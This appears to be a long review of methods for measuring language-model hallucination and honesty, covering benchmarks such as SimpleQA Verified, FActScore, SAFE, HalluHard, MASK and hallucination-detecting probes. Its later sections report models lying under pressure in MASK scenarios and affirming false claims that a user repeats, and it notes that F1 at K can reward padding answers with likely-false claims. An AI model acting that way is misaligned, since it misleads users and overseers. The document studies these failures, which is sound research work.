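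The two-annotator check covered questions one at a time and missed faults in the collection as a whole. When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cleaned the collection to make *SimpleQA Verified*, they found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, apparently written to a formula that satisfied the rules. Nearly a third of all the answers were dates. A model that was particularly weak on dates or Colombian local history would lose more points than it should.

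| Step in the cleaning | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and kinds of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest | 1,000 |

Haas and colleagues removed only 145 questions because of doubts about their answers. Most of the other questions they removed were redundant, over-represented or drawn from restricted websites. When they chose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This made the test harder, but removing faulty questions made it easier, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in September 2025, has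 an F-score of 55.1% on the original test and 55.6% on the cleaned version. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points, but some of that drop was to be expected because its own mistakes had helped select the questions.

Haas and colleagues also revised the instructions to the grader. To find weak spots, they had it grade each reply ten times, then read the replies on which its verdicts varied most. One problem was that the old instructions required a number to match the reference to the last significant figure. A model that gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The new reference answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, which shows that part of any live score depends on how strict the grader is. A reply that lists several possible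 answers now counts as not attempted, and earns no credit, unless the model settles on one of them.

Models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so Haas and colleagues recommend it only for testing what a model has memorised. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search had already reached 95.1% on the original version. About 3% of the questions are faulty, which leaves little room to measure further improvement in models that can search.

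### Long answers: one claim at a time

A biography or an explanation contains many statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole would discard most of the information. In 2023, the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 facts each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore judges each "atomic fact" separately, where an atomic fact is a short statement that conveys one piece of information.

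The score of an answer *y* is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (number of supported facts in y) / (number of facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it answered. Prompts that it declined do not count.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model listed the facts in each biography, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then searched Wikipedia and marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. The scores depend heavily on who the biographies are about. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

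PerplexityAI's score also shows how the aggregation rule can change what a number means. Irrelevant facts lower a system's score as much as unsupported ones, and PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person, had more irrelevant facts than unsupported ones. Excluding irrelevant facts would bring its score to about 85%.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates its three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well. But "supported" is not the same as "true". When PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, the annotators marked this as unsupported because his Wikipedia page does not mention any donations. Equal weights also mean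 that a wrong profession lowers the score no more than a wrong date for a minor film.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the process. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge each fact. The program's estimate of a system's score was within two percentage points of the score from human checking. They used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

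SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google. According to Fan and colleagues, most later work on long answers uses it. SAFE extracts self-contained claims from the answer. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, gets the results and writes another query, continuing for five rounds before it decides whether the results support the claim. The model gets only the short snippets on the results page, not the full web pages. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote further down a web page, and it can accept a false claim if a snippet is ambiguous.

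Errors can also arise before any search, when a program splits the text into claims. Bang and colleagues, whose LongWiki task checks long answers against Wikipedia, illustrate this step with a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress. The sentence describes a chrysanthemum design similar to another flag's but smaller, on a white background, in a square shape. Their list of claims covers the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape but omits the size comparison, so a judge would never check it.

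### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

The share of claims that are supported is called precision. A model can raise its precision by saying little, as Min and colleagues acknowledged, because a few safe facts are easier to get right than a full account. SAFE added a measure of quantity, recall at K, where K is the number of supported facts that the tester would like an answer to contain. If an answer makes N claims and S of them are supported, then:

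precision = S / N

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 15 are supported, and K is 32. Its precision is 15/20, or 0.75. Its recall is 15/32, or 0.47, and its F1 is 0.58. The table compares this answer with a cautious one and a long one.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1 at 32 |
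|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The four-claim answer ranks first on precision and the 40-claim answer ranks last, but F1 reverses the order. Rankings of real models also change with the metric. On LongWiki, Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest precision of 13 models, at 65.2%, but ranked fifth on F1, at 32. Llama 3.1 405B had a precision of only 56.9% but ranked above it on F1 because its answers contained more supported claims.

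The correction can be too strong. When S is no greater than K, F1 simplifies to 2S / (N + K). An extra claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than S / (N + K), which is half the current F1. For the 20-claim answer, that threshold is 15/52, or 29%. A model trained to maximise this score could therefore benefit from adding claims that are more likely false than true, until it had made 32 supported ones. F1 at K is a reasonable measure of how informative and accurate an answer is overall, but a poor measure of truthfulness, by which the four-claim answer is the best of the three.

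Evaluators also choose the value of K. Bang and colleagues use 32 and *FactAlign* uses 100. The 20-claim answer would score 0.58 at K = 32 but 0.25 at K = 100, so scores at different values of K are not comparable. *FactAlign* also replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia. Its counts of supported claims correlated closely with SAFE's (0.93), but its counts of unsupported claims correlated less closely (0.82). The choice of source evidently matters more when a program has to decide that evidence is missing.

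### A different check for each task

Some claims are better checked against a specialised source than an encyclopaedia or a search engine. For example, if a model writes a program that loads a software package, the official package index shows whether the package exists, without anyone having to interpret text. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. It has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, each with its own way of splitting an answer and its own checker, called a verifier.

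| Task | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Python programs | Whether each imported package is in the Python Package Index |
| Scientific references | Whether each title is in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers |
| Summaries and simplified texts | Whether the original text supports each fact, as judged by GPT-3.5 |
| Biographies | Whether Wikipedia supports each fact, by the FActScore method |
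| Meetings between historical figures who never overlapped | Whether the model denies that they met, as judged by Llama 2 70B |

The other three tasks ask questions whose answers follow from a rule or a list, such as whether 7411 is a prime number. Because the checks run automatically, Ravichander and colleagues could score about 150,000 answers from 14 models. Verifiers that used language models agreed with human labels on 91% of the sampled facts for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for the historical meetings.

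GPT-4's hallucination score, the average share of unsupported units in its answers, ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task. Scores on any one task poorly predicted scores on the others, so a model's overall hallucination rate depends largely on which tasks the test includes.

A precise verifier can also be narrow. In the scientific references task, the prompts ask for papers that support false claims, such as that chloroquine cures the coronavirus, but the verifier checks only whether the titles exist. A model gets a perfect score if it lists real papers on chloroquine, even if none of them supports the claim. Ravichander and colleagues left this kind of error to later work.

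### Conversations: HalluHard

HalluHard checks both. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model under test answers, a second language model plays the user and generates a follow-up question based on the conversation. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test receives the whole conversation so far at each turn.

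On the three topics other than programming, a program extracts claims that come with a citation. A language model then searches the web for up to five rounds and stops early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, the program opens the sources, including PDF files, and selects the most relevant passages. The judge then makes two decisions:

- whether the cited source exists and matches the details given;
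- whether the source supports what the model wrote about it.

If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim about SimpleQA cites the right paper, so a judge that only looked up the title would have accepted it. But the claim says that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change.

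The rules are strict. Under the instructions for legal cases, a claim fails the first check if any detail in its citation is wrong, such as the year, and fails the second if the source supports only part of it. Some claims that fail are true but have a faulty citation, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are false.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions on each of these topics and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, where models seldom cite sources, the judge instead checks the whole response for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist. A response with even one such error counts as a hallucination. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, published in February 2026.

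| Topic | Unit | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | Claims | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | Claims | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | Claims | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | Responses | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | Mixed | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The averages of 60% and 30% don't show how much the effect of search varied by domain. Search removed about two-thirds of the failures on research and medicine but only a quarter of those on law, and programming got slightly worse. The averages also combine a share of claims with a share of responses, so they are useful for ranking models but don't measure any single thing a user would encounter.

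Search reduced failures proportionally more on the first check than on the second. On research questions, Opus 4.5 failed the first check, which tests whether the source exists and is cited correctly, for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. Its failure rate on the second check fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the failure rate fell from 28.1% to 6.4% on the first check, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% on the second. A search result usually contains a paper's title and authors, which is enough to get the citation right. The details needed for the second check are in the full text, which is often a PDF that the models could not open.

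Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT more research papers. This probably explains much of the gap between Claude's 29.5% and GPT's 51.6%, because an encyclopaedia entry is easier to read and describe correctly. For some users, however, these easier sources would be less valuable.

### What new answers reveal

A stored-answer benchmark could not have detected that difference in sources, because it arose from the models' choice of what to assert. Fan and colleagues examined this choice with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. For art and research, they worded the questions about real and invented items the same way, asking, for instance, about a little-known painting from a real gallery and about one that never existed. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to make up details about the real ones.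 Fan and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to guess about a real but obscure painting because it has usually seen some trace of it.

How much there is to check also depends on the model and its settings. In Min and colleagues' test, InstructGPT's biographies averaged 26 facts and PerplexityAI's averaged 41. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources on legal questions without reasoning and 920 at high reasoning effort. A rate per claim doesn't reflect these differences in quantity, even though an answer with twice as many claims and the same precision contains twice as many errors.

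Each part of an answer depends on what the model has already written. Min and colleagues found that, for all three systems they tested, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the beginning. They think this is probably because models start with well-documented facts, such as nationality, and because early errors lead to later ones. A test of short answers would miss this decline. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on SimpleQA, which tests short answers, predicts accuracy in long texts.

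HalluHard extends the observation to whole conversations. On law, research and medicine, hallucination rates generally rose from one turn to the next, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own mistakes. On research questions, 20.5% of the incorrect references in first answers from GPT-5.2 without reasoning reappeared later (34 of 166), compared with 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256).

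These repetitions show that early errors persist, but there are too few repetitions to establish that persistence causes most of the rise. The simulated user is told to ask specific follow-up questions, and in law or medicine these may be harder to answer than general ones. In programming, where conversations moved from building a whole application to fixing one function, the rate fell over the three turns. To separate the two explanations, a tester could correct the errors in the first answer, ask the model the same follow-up question and see whether the later answers improve.

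## Does recognising a false answer show that a model will not give one?

Using a model's score on stored answers to rate how truthful it is when it writes requires two inferences. The first is that if a model marks "Tokyo" as false, it knows something about where the latest Olympics took place. This is fairly safe if the test controls for surface cues. The second is that the model will use this knowledge when someone asks it the question. A stored-answer test can't check this, because the model doesn't write any answers in it.

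Luo, Xiao and Ma (2023), in *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, objected that a model may correctly classify one false response and still produce a different one later. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, but a stored test item contains only one or a few of the wrong ones. A model that rejects "Labour Party" in the HaluEval item about the Royal Spa Centre might still answer "Liberal Party" if asked directly. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers when instructed to, so they may not be the mistakes that the tested model tends to make.

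### Mistakes that a model can identify

A model may even make a false claim that it rejects when shown the claim separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. All the numbers were prime, and none of the senators or routes existed. A model that answered wrongly would therefore tend to invent something checkable to support its answer, such as a factor or a senator's name.

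ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6%. Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claims from the explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had said that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3577, but in the new session it said that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. ChatGPT rejected 67.4% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.0%, so GPT-4 was better at recognising its errors even though it made more of them.

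Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", but these questions take more steps of reasoning than a model can do before its first word. The opening was therefore often a wrong guess, and the explanation stayed consistent with it. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could identify as false.

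The questions were chosen to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The follow-up questions were also easier than the originals, since dividing by 3 is simpler than testing whether a number is prime. And because every extracted claim was false, a model inclined to answer "no" would seem better at recognising errors than it is. But a constant leaning towards "no" cannot explain the results on senators and flights, where the model's original mistake was to say "yes".

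In longer answers, one error also makes another more likely. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in open Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The effect persisted in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which makes it less likely that difficult topics alone explain it. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. Chakrabarti did not ask the models to check their claims separately, so it is unclear how many of these later errors they would have recognised.

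### Recognition without recall

Snowballing requires an initial error, but models can also recognise answers that they fail to recall when asked a simple question. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could supply the answers and whether it could judge proposed ones. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to supply them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

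They found a similar gap in commercial models. GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for 50% of professional basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of those that Davidson and colleagues had altered by up to ten points, an average of 84%. The two tasks are not directly comparable, because guessing earns 50% on the second and almost nothing on the first. Suppose that GPT 5.4 could reliably judge a share *k* of the scores and tossed a coin for the rest:

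k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.84, so k = 0.68

Even after this correction for guessing, the model recognised considerably more scores than it could recall. The result also depends on the false candidates, since an implausible score would be easier to reject.

Models can fail to produce a correct answer even when they encode it. Gekhman and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) ranked candidate answers by a score computed from the model's internal states. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer ranked above every wrong one, yet the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) estimate that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts tested. The models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly and 11–12% when they could think first.

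Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning made no meaningful difference to recall. They compared levels of reasoning effort, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with answering directly, which may explain some of the disagreement. Old basketball scores also offer little to reason from. Training can narrow the gap too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning that rewards a model's rare correct answers makes those answers more frequent without adding new facts. A tester therefore can't assume that the gap measured in one model will be the same in the next.

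### Errors that a model accepts but would not make

The inference can also make a model look less truthful than it is. After their models had learned the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues changed the answers in the training text and continued training. The models switched to the new answers and almost stopped giving the old ones, but when shown either answer, they still accepted it as true. In the same way, a model might always answer "Paris" to the Olympics question and still mark "Tokyo" as true.

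Commercial models showed a weaker version of this. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a given position in the American charts in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. This weakness would lower a model's score on a stored-answer benchmark that uses outdated facts as its false answers, even if the model's own answers were up to date.

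Errors written by other systems raise a related problem. Luo and colleagues pointed out that models differ in background knowledge, so one may notice a mistake that another overlooks. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* tested six models on finding hallucinations in replies from real conversations. Only two found more than half, and the better of these found 72%. This does not show whether the six would have made the errors they missed; a tester would have to put the original questions to them as well. A model that gives short, cautious answers could make few such errors and still overlook them in another system's text.

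### Do the two scores rise together?

A defender of stored answers can reply that recognition and production draw on the same knowledge, so models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Even if neither guarantees the other, that correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to rank models.

In the clearest measurement, models that were better at finding false details also tended to write more accurate descriptions. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, had 14 models describe subjects from Chinese Wikipedia and scored the descriptions with FActScore. The same models had to locate false details that other language models had inserted into Chinese texts. The correlation between the two scores was 0.832, or 0.741 when calculated from the models' ranks. Qiu and colleagues attribute the correlation mainly to the factual knowledge that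 both tasks require.

However, the two tasks did not use the same facts, and the models ranged so widely, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, that almost any two tests of knowledge would probably correlate. The figure is weaker evidence of whether a stored-answer test can separate two models of similar ability, which testers often want to know.

Few published studies measure the correlation between recognising and giving false answers about the same facts. The nearest evidence comes from tests that ask the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares 850 pairs of results in which the same chatbot answered the same news question both ways. Removing the options lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the models' ranking stayed the same. The gap also varies by subject.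 In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but showed no clear difference on a small set of questions about AI. Part of any such gap may come from grading, because multiple-choice answers are checked against a fixed key, while free answers have to be judged without one.

The model that is better at checking answers is not always better at producing them. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports that OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at checking answers but worse at producing them. Those questions require more than recall, so the result may not extend to simple facts.

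A correlation across models also does not show which answers a particular model will get wrong. *RankAlign* (2025) addresses this by comparing two scores for each candidate answer, one for how readily a model generates it and one for how strongly the model endorses it when asked to check. A model is consistent if the two scores correlate across all the answers. Training models to align the scores reduced the discrepancy by an average of 31.8%, but much of it remained.

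### When a user repeats the falsehood

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested recognition and production on claims that the models themselves had written. Their method, HAUNT (Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial), has three steps:

1. A model writes two true and two false claims about a film or novel.
2. Without seeing the labels, it judges those claims and the other models' claims as true or false, or says that it does not know.
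3. In a conversation, a user describes the model's two false claims as favourite scenes.

They applied it to 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. In one conversation, DeepSeek praised a failed escape that it had invented for *The Shawshank Redemption*. The table shows the results for films. The first two columns give the share of verdicts that matched the original labels, excluding "I don't know" replies.

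| Model | Own claims | All five models' claims | Failures when a user repeated the false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | 94.8% | Very few |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 92.7% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 91.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 90.9% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 90.6% | 64.6% |

Grok and DeepSeek were about one point apart at judging the full set of claims, but 53 points apart when a user repeated the false ones. Yet the two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs of models (Kendall's tau = 0.8). A stored-answer test can therefore put models in nearly the right order and still miss a large difference in behaviour. If the ranking uses only each model's own claims, tau falls to 0.2. Five models are too few to estimate either tau precisely.

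The models supplied the labels, so the verdicts measure consistency rather than accuracy. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that a model that accepts a supposedly false scene may be correcting its own earlier mistake. The high scores in the first two columns suggest that this is uncommon, although models can share mistaken beliefs.

The third step also tests something narrower than ordinary question answering, because the user is confidently wrong. The form of the pressure matters too, since GPT-5 resisted most of its own false claims but often went along with a vaguer suggestion in a separate test. Dutta and colleagues discussed each film with the model and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". GPT-5 confirmed that there was one in 46.1% of the films, although the researchers estimate that only about 12% mention Hitler. Claude Opus 4 did so in 7.8%.

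### Belief, statement and truth

Neither kind of test alone can establish that a model is dishonest when it rejects a claim and later affirms it. Honesty depends on whether the model's statement matches its belief, but a stored-answer test compares something like the belief with the truth, and a live test compares the statement with the truth. The table lists the possibilities for the Olympics question, assuming that the model's verdicts on stored answers reveal what it believes.

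| Belief | Statement | Stored-answer test | Live test | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Paris | Tokyo | Pass | Fail | No |
| Tokyo | Tokyo | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Tokyo | Paris | Fail | Pass | No |

Each test passes one honest model and one dishonest one. Telling them apart requires comparing a model's belief with its statement about the same fact, as MASK does. Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 scenarios that pressure a model to misstate a fact. To check that the model's belief is stable, they ask a neutral question about the fact three times and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. A language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. Evasive replies and unstable beliefs do not count as lies.

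The leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of scenarios. The most capable models tended to have accurate beliefs in over 70% of cases, but none was explicitly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. On these scenarios, a test of knowledge would tend to favour the larger models even though they lied more.

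The labels are imperfect, agreeing with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150. When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. A more basic objection is that some responses may not count as the model's own statements. Some scenarios ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes in its list of MASK's six types. Ren and colleagues build an intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each reply, and a critic could say that in some cases the model is following instructions to write for someone else rather than lying.

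*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, defines a lie without reference to intent. Any statement that a model believes to be false counts, even if the model was "confused" when making it. By that standard, the false factors that GPT-4 gave for prime numbers could count as lies, since it rejected many of them when asked separately. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, they would be errors unless GPT-4 meant to mislead.

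One test by Wang and colleagues also shows why a live evaluation needs more than neutral questions. They selected multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly when the request was neutral and incorrectly when the user implied a harmful purpose. A neutral test of either kind would miss these errors.

Recognition can still help catch such statements afterwards. When Wang and colleagues asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, the average AUROC over five settings, including MASK, was 0.82. It rose to 0.88 when they gave the task to a version of the model they had trained to be more honest.

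## Do detectors tested on stored answers work on other models' answers?

A stored-answer benchmark tests a detector directly, because a detector's task is to judge existing text, but it tests a model that writes answers only indirectly. It is unclear whether a detector's results on the benchmark carry over to other text. People usually run a detector on answers from newer models than those in the benchmark, and the detector may have learned patterns specific to the older ones. How much this matters depends largely on what the detector takes as input.

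### Text and internal signals

Some detectors use only the question and the answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, trained a language model, Qwen-2.5-7b, to do this. It chooses criteria that suit the question, weights them, scores the answer on each and combines the scores into a mark from 1 to 10. In one example, the detector assesses the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It gives factual grounding 60% of the weight, identifies the location as St. Moritz, Switzerland, and marks the answer 1 out of 10. The final score for each answer is the average of five such marks.

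Other detectors use signals from inside a language model. Many use a small classifier, called a probe, that learns from labelled answers how to weigh the numbers in the model's hidden states. Some also use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens.

For these detectors, it matters who wrote the answer. An answer is on-policy if the network the detector reads also wrote it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. A tester can still get internal signals for an off-policy answer by replaying it, which means running the question and the stored answer through the network as though the network had written the answer.

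When a model is rerun on the same prompt and its own stored answer, it produces the same hidden states as before, because it computes them from the tokens so far. *FLaG* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects its detector's signals this way. When the answer comes from another model, the signals describe the state of the model reading the text, which may differ from the state of the model that wrote it. A low-probability word may be a guess by the writing model, or it may only be a word that the reading model was unlikely to produce. The two models may also have learned different facts, so the reading model's signals may look normal on a claim that the writing model made up.

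The same wrong answer can also have different causes in different models, and a label of "false" on a stored answer doesn't record whether its writer didn't know the right answer or was misled. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) therefore build a separate set of errors for each model. They ask the model each question five times. If it never answers correctly, they assume that it doesn't know the answer. One to three right answers mean that it has no clear preference, and four or five mean that it knows the answer. They keep only the questions the model knows, then provoke errors by starting the prompt with wrong answers to other questions, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H.

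Simhi and colleagues also tried to steer models away from errors by adjusting their internal activity. This worked better when they derived the adjustment from signals recorded before the answer rather than after it. Replaying another model's answer cannot recover that model's early signals, because before the answer begins, the reading network has processed only the question and its state reflects the answer it would have generated itself.

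### Three detectors that failed on a new model

In October 2026, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, reported a pilot study with three models of about 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered up to 1,000 questions from each of seven benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, conversation, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Deng and colleagues trained three types of detector on a fifth of each model's answers:

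- MM compares an answer's hidden state with the average states of true and false answers;
- SAPLMA trains a small neural network to predict the label from the hidden states;
- SEP learns to estimate from one answer how much the model's answers to that question would vary in meaning.

All three types of detector did well on the remaining answers from the model they had trained on. On the other two models' answers, their AUROCs fell close to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

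In this test, each detector took as input the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so the answers were on-policy, but the detector had been trained on a different model's hidden states. All three models' hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, so the detectors could be applied without conversion. However, nothing in training makes the thousandth number mean the same thing in Llama as in Qwen.

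As a simplified case, suppose the second network held exactly the same information as the first, but with its axes rotated at random. A probe for the second network would need its weights rotated in the same way. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the old and rotated weights would typically be about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The old probe would therefore measure almost nothing relevant to truth.

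Deng and colleagues measured how much real networks differ in which questions they represent similarly. For each of 5,000 questions, they found the ten other questions with the most similar hidden states in one model, then counted how many of these were also among the ten most similar in another model. The average was between 0.3 and 1.1 out of ten, which is far above chance but too low for a probe to depend on.

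A larger experiment with eight models confirmed the pilot. Deng and colleagues trained detectors on two families of models and tested them on the third. Four types of probe had average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52. When the model stayed the same and the benchmark changed, they scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The two experiments used different training sets, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that changing the model lowers detector performance more than changing the questions does.

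CHORD is designed to work on unseen models. It uses the relations between hidden states, such as the distances between the states of different tokens and layers, because these are more alike across networks than the raw numbers. Its training also repeatedly holds out one model to stand in for an unseen one. CHORD's average AUROC on unseen families was 0.804, compared with 0.715 for InterrogateLLM, the best method that needed no training. CHORD's score fell to 0.708 without the component that weighs the relations, and to 0.727 without the held-out models. A detector that reads hidden states can therefore transfer to a new network, but in this experiment it needed both features to clearly outperform methods that need no training.

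### Why other papers report good transfer

Two other papers from 2026 are much more encouraging. Ye and colleagues' detector, FLaG, combines hidden states with seven statistics, including the average and lowest probabilities of the answer's tokens. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, training the detector on one of these four models and testing it on the others. Its AUROC was above 0.72 in every case. Yang and colleagues trained their text-only detector on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. It scored 0.86 on that model and between 0.79 and 0.93 on six others.

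| | CHORD pilot | FLaG | Criteria probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector reads | Hidden states | Hidden states and token probabilities | Question and answer |
| Models | 3, from three families | 4, from two families | 7, from two families |
| Questions | Seven benchmarks, including mathematics and code | Four question-answering sets | Four question-answering sets |
| Labels | Language model as judge | Language model as judge | BLEURT, a text-similarity program |
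| AUROC on other models | Near 0.5 | Above 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.97 |

The choice of questions cannot explain the conflict, because both Deng and Yang tested SAPLMA on TriviaQA. In Deng and colleagues' larger experiment, SAPLMA scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on the eight unseen models. When Yang and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored between 0.64 and 0.78 on their six other models.

The labels matter more, because faulty ones can change which detector wins. BLEURT rates how similar an answer is to the reference answer, and Yang and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as true. When Ye and colleagues checked 100 labels by hand, BLEURT's labels matched human judgments on 65%, while those from their own judge, a large Qwen3 model, matched on 99%. Yang and colleagues also trained their detector to predict BLEURT's ratings, so part of its lead may come from predicting BLEURT well. On Llama-3.1-8B's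 answers to TriviaQA, it beat SAPLMA by 7.7 points with BLEURT labels but by only 0.4 points when DeepSeek-V3, another language model, supplied the ratings. Faulty labels can't explain the collapse in the CHORD pilot, however, because the same labelling method gave good results within each model.

The most likely explanation is that the papers transferred different things. Yang and colleagues attribute the performance losses of SAPLMA and similar detectors to changes in the features of a "proxy model", which suggests that they replayed every answer through the model the detector was trained on. One of their target models, Llama-3.1-70B, has hidden states twice as long as Llama-3.1-8B's, so a probe for the smaller model could not have taken them as input directly. Ye and colleagues do not say which model's hidden states FLaG uses in the transfer test, but Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also have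 hidden states of different lengths, which again suggests replay.

If so, Deng and colleagues used a detector with a network it was not trained on, while the other two groups kept the detector's original network and had it read new text. A text-only detector always works the second way, because it reads every answer with its own network. Confirming this explanation would require testing a single probe both ways on the same answers.

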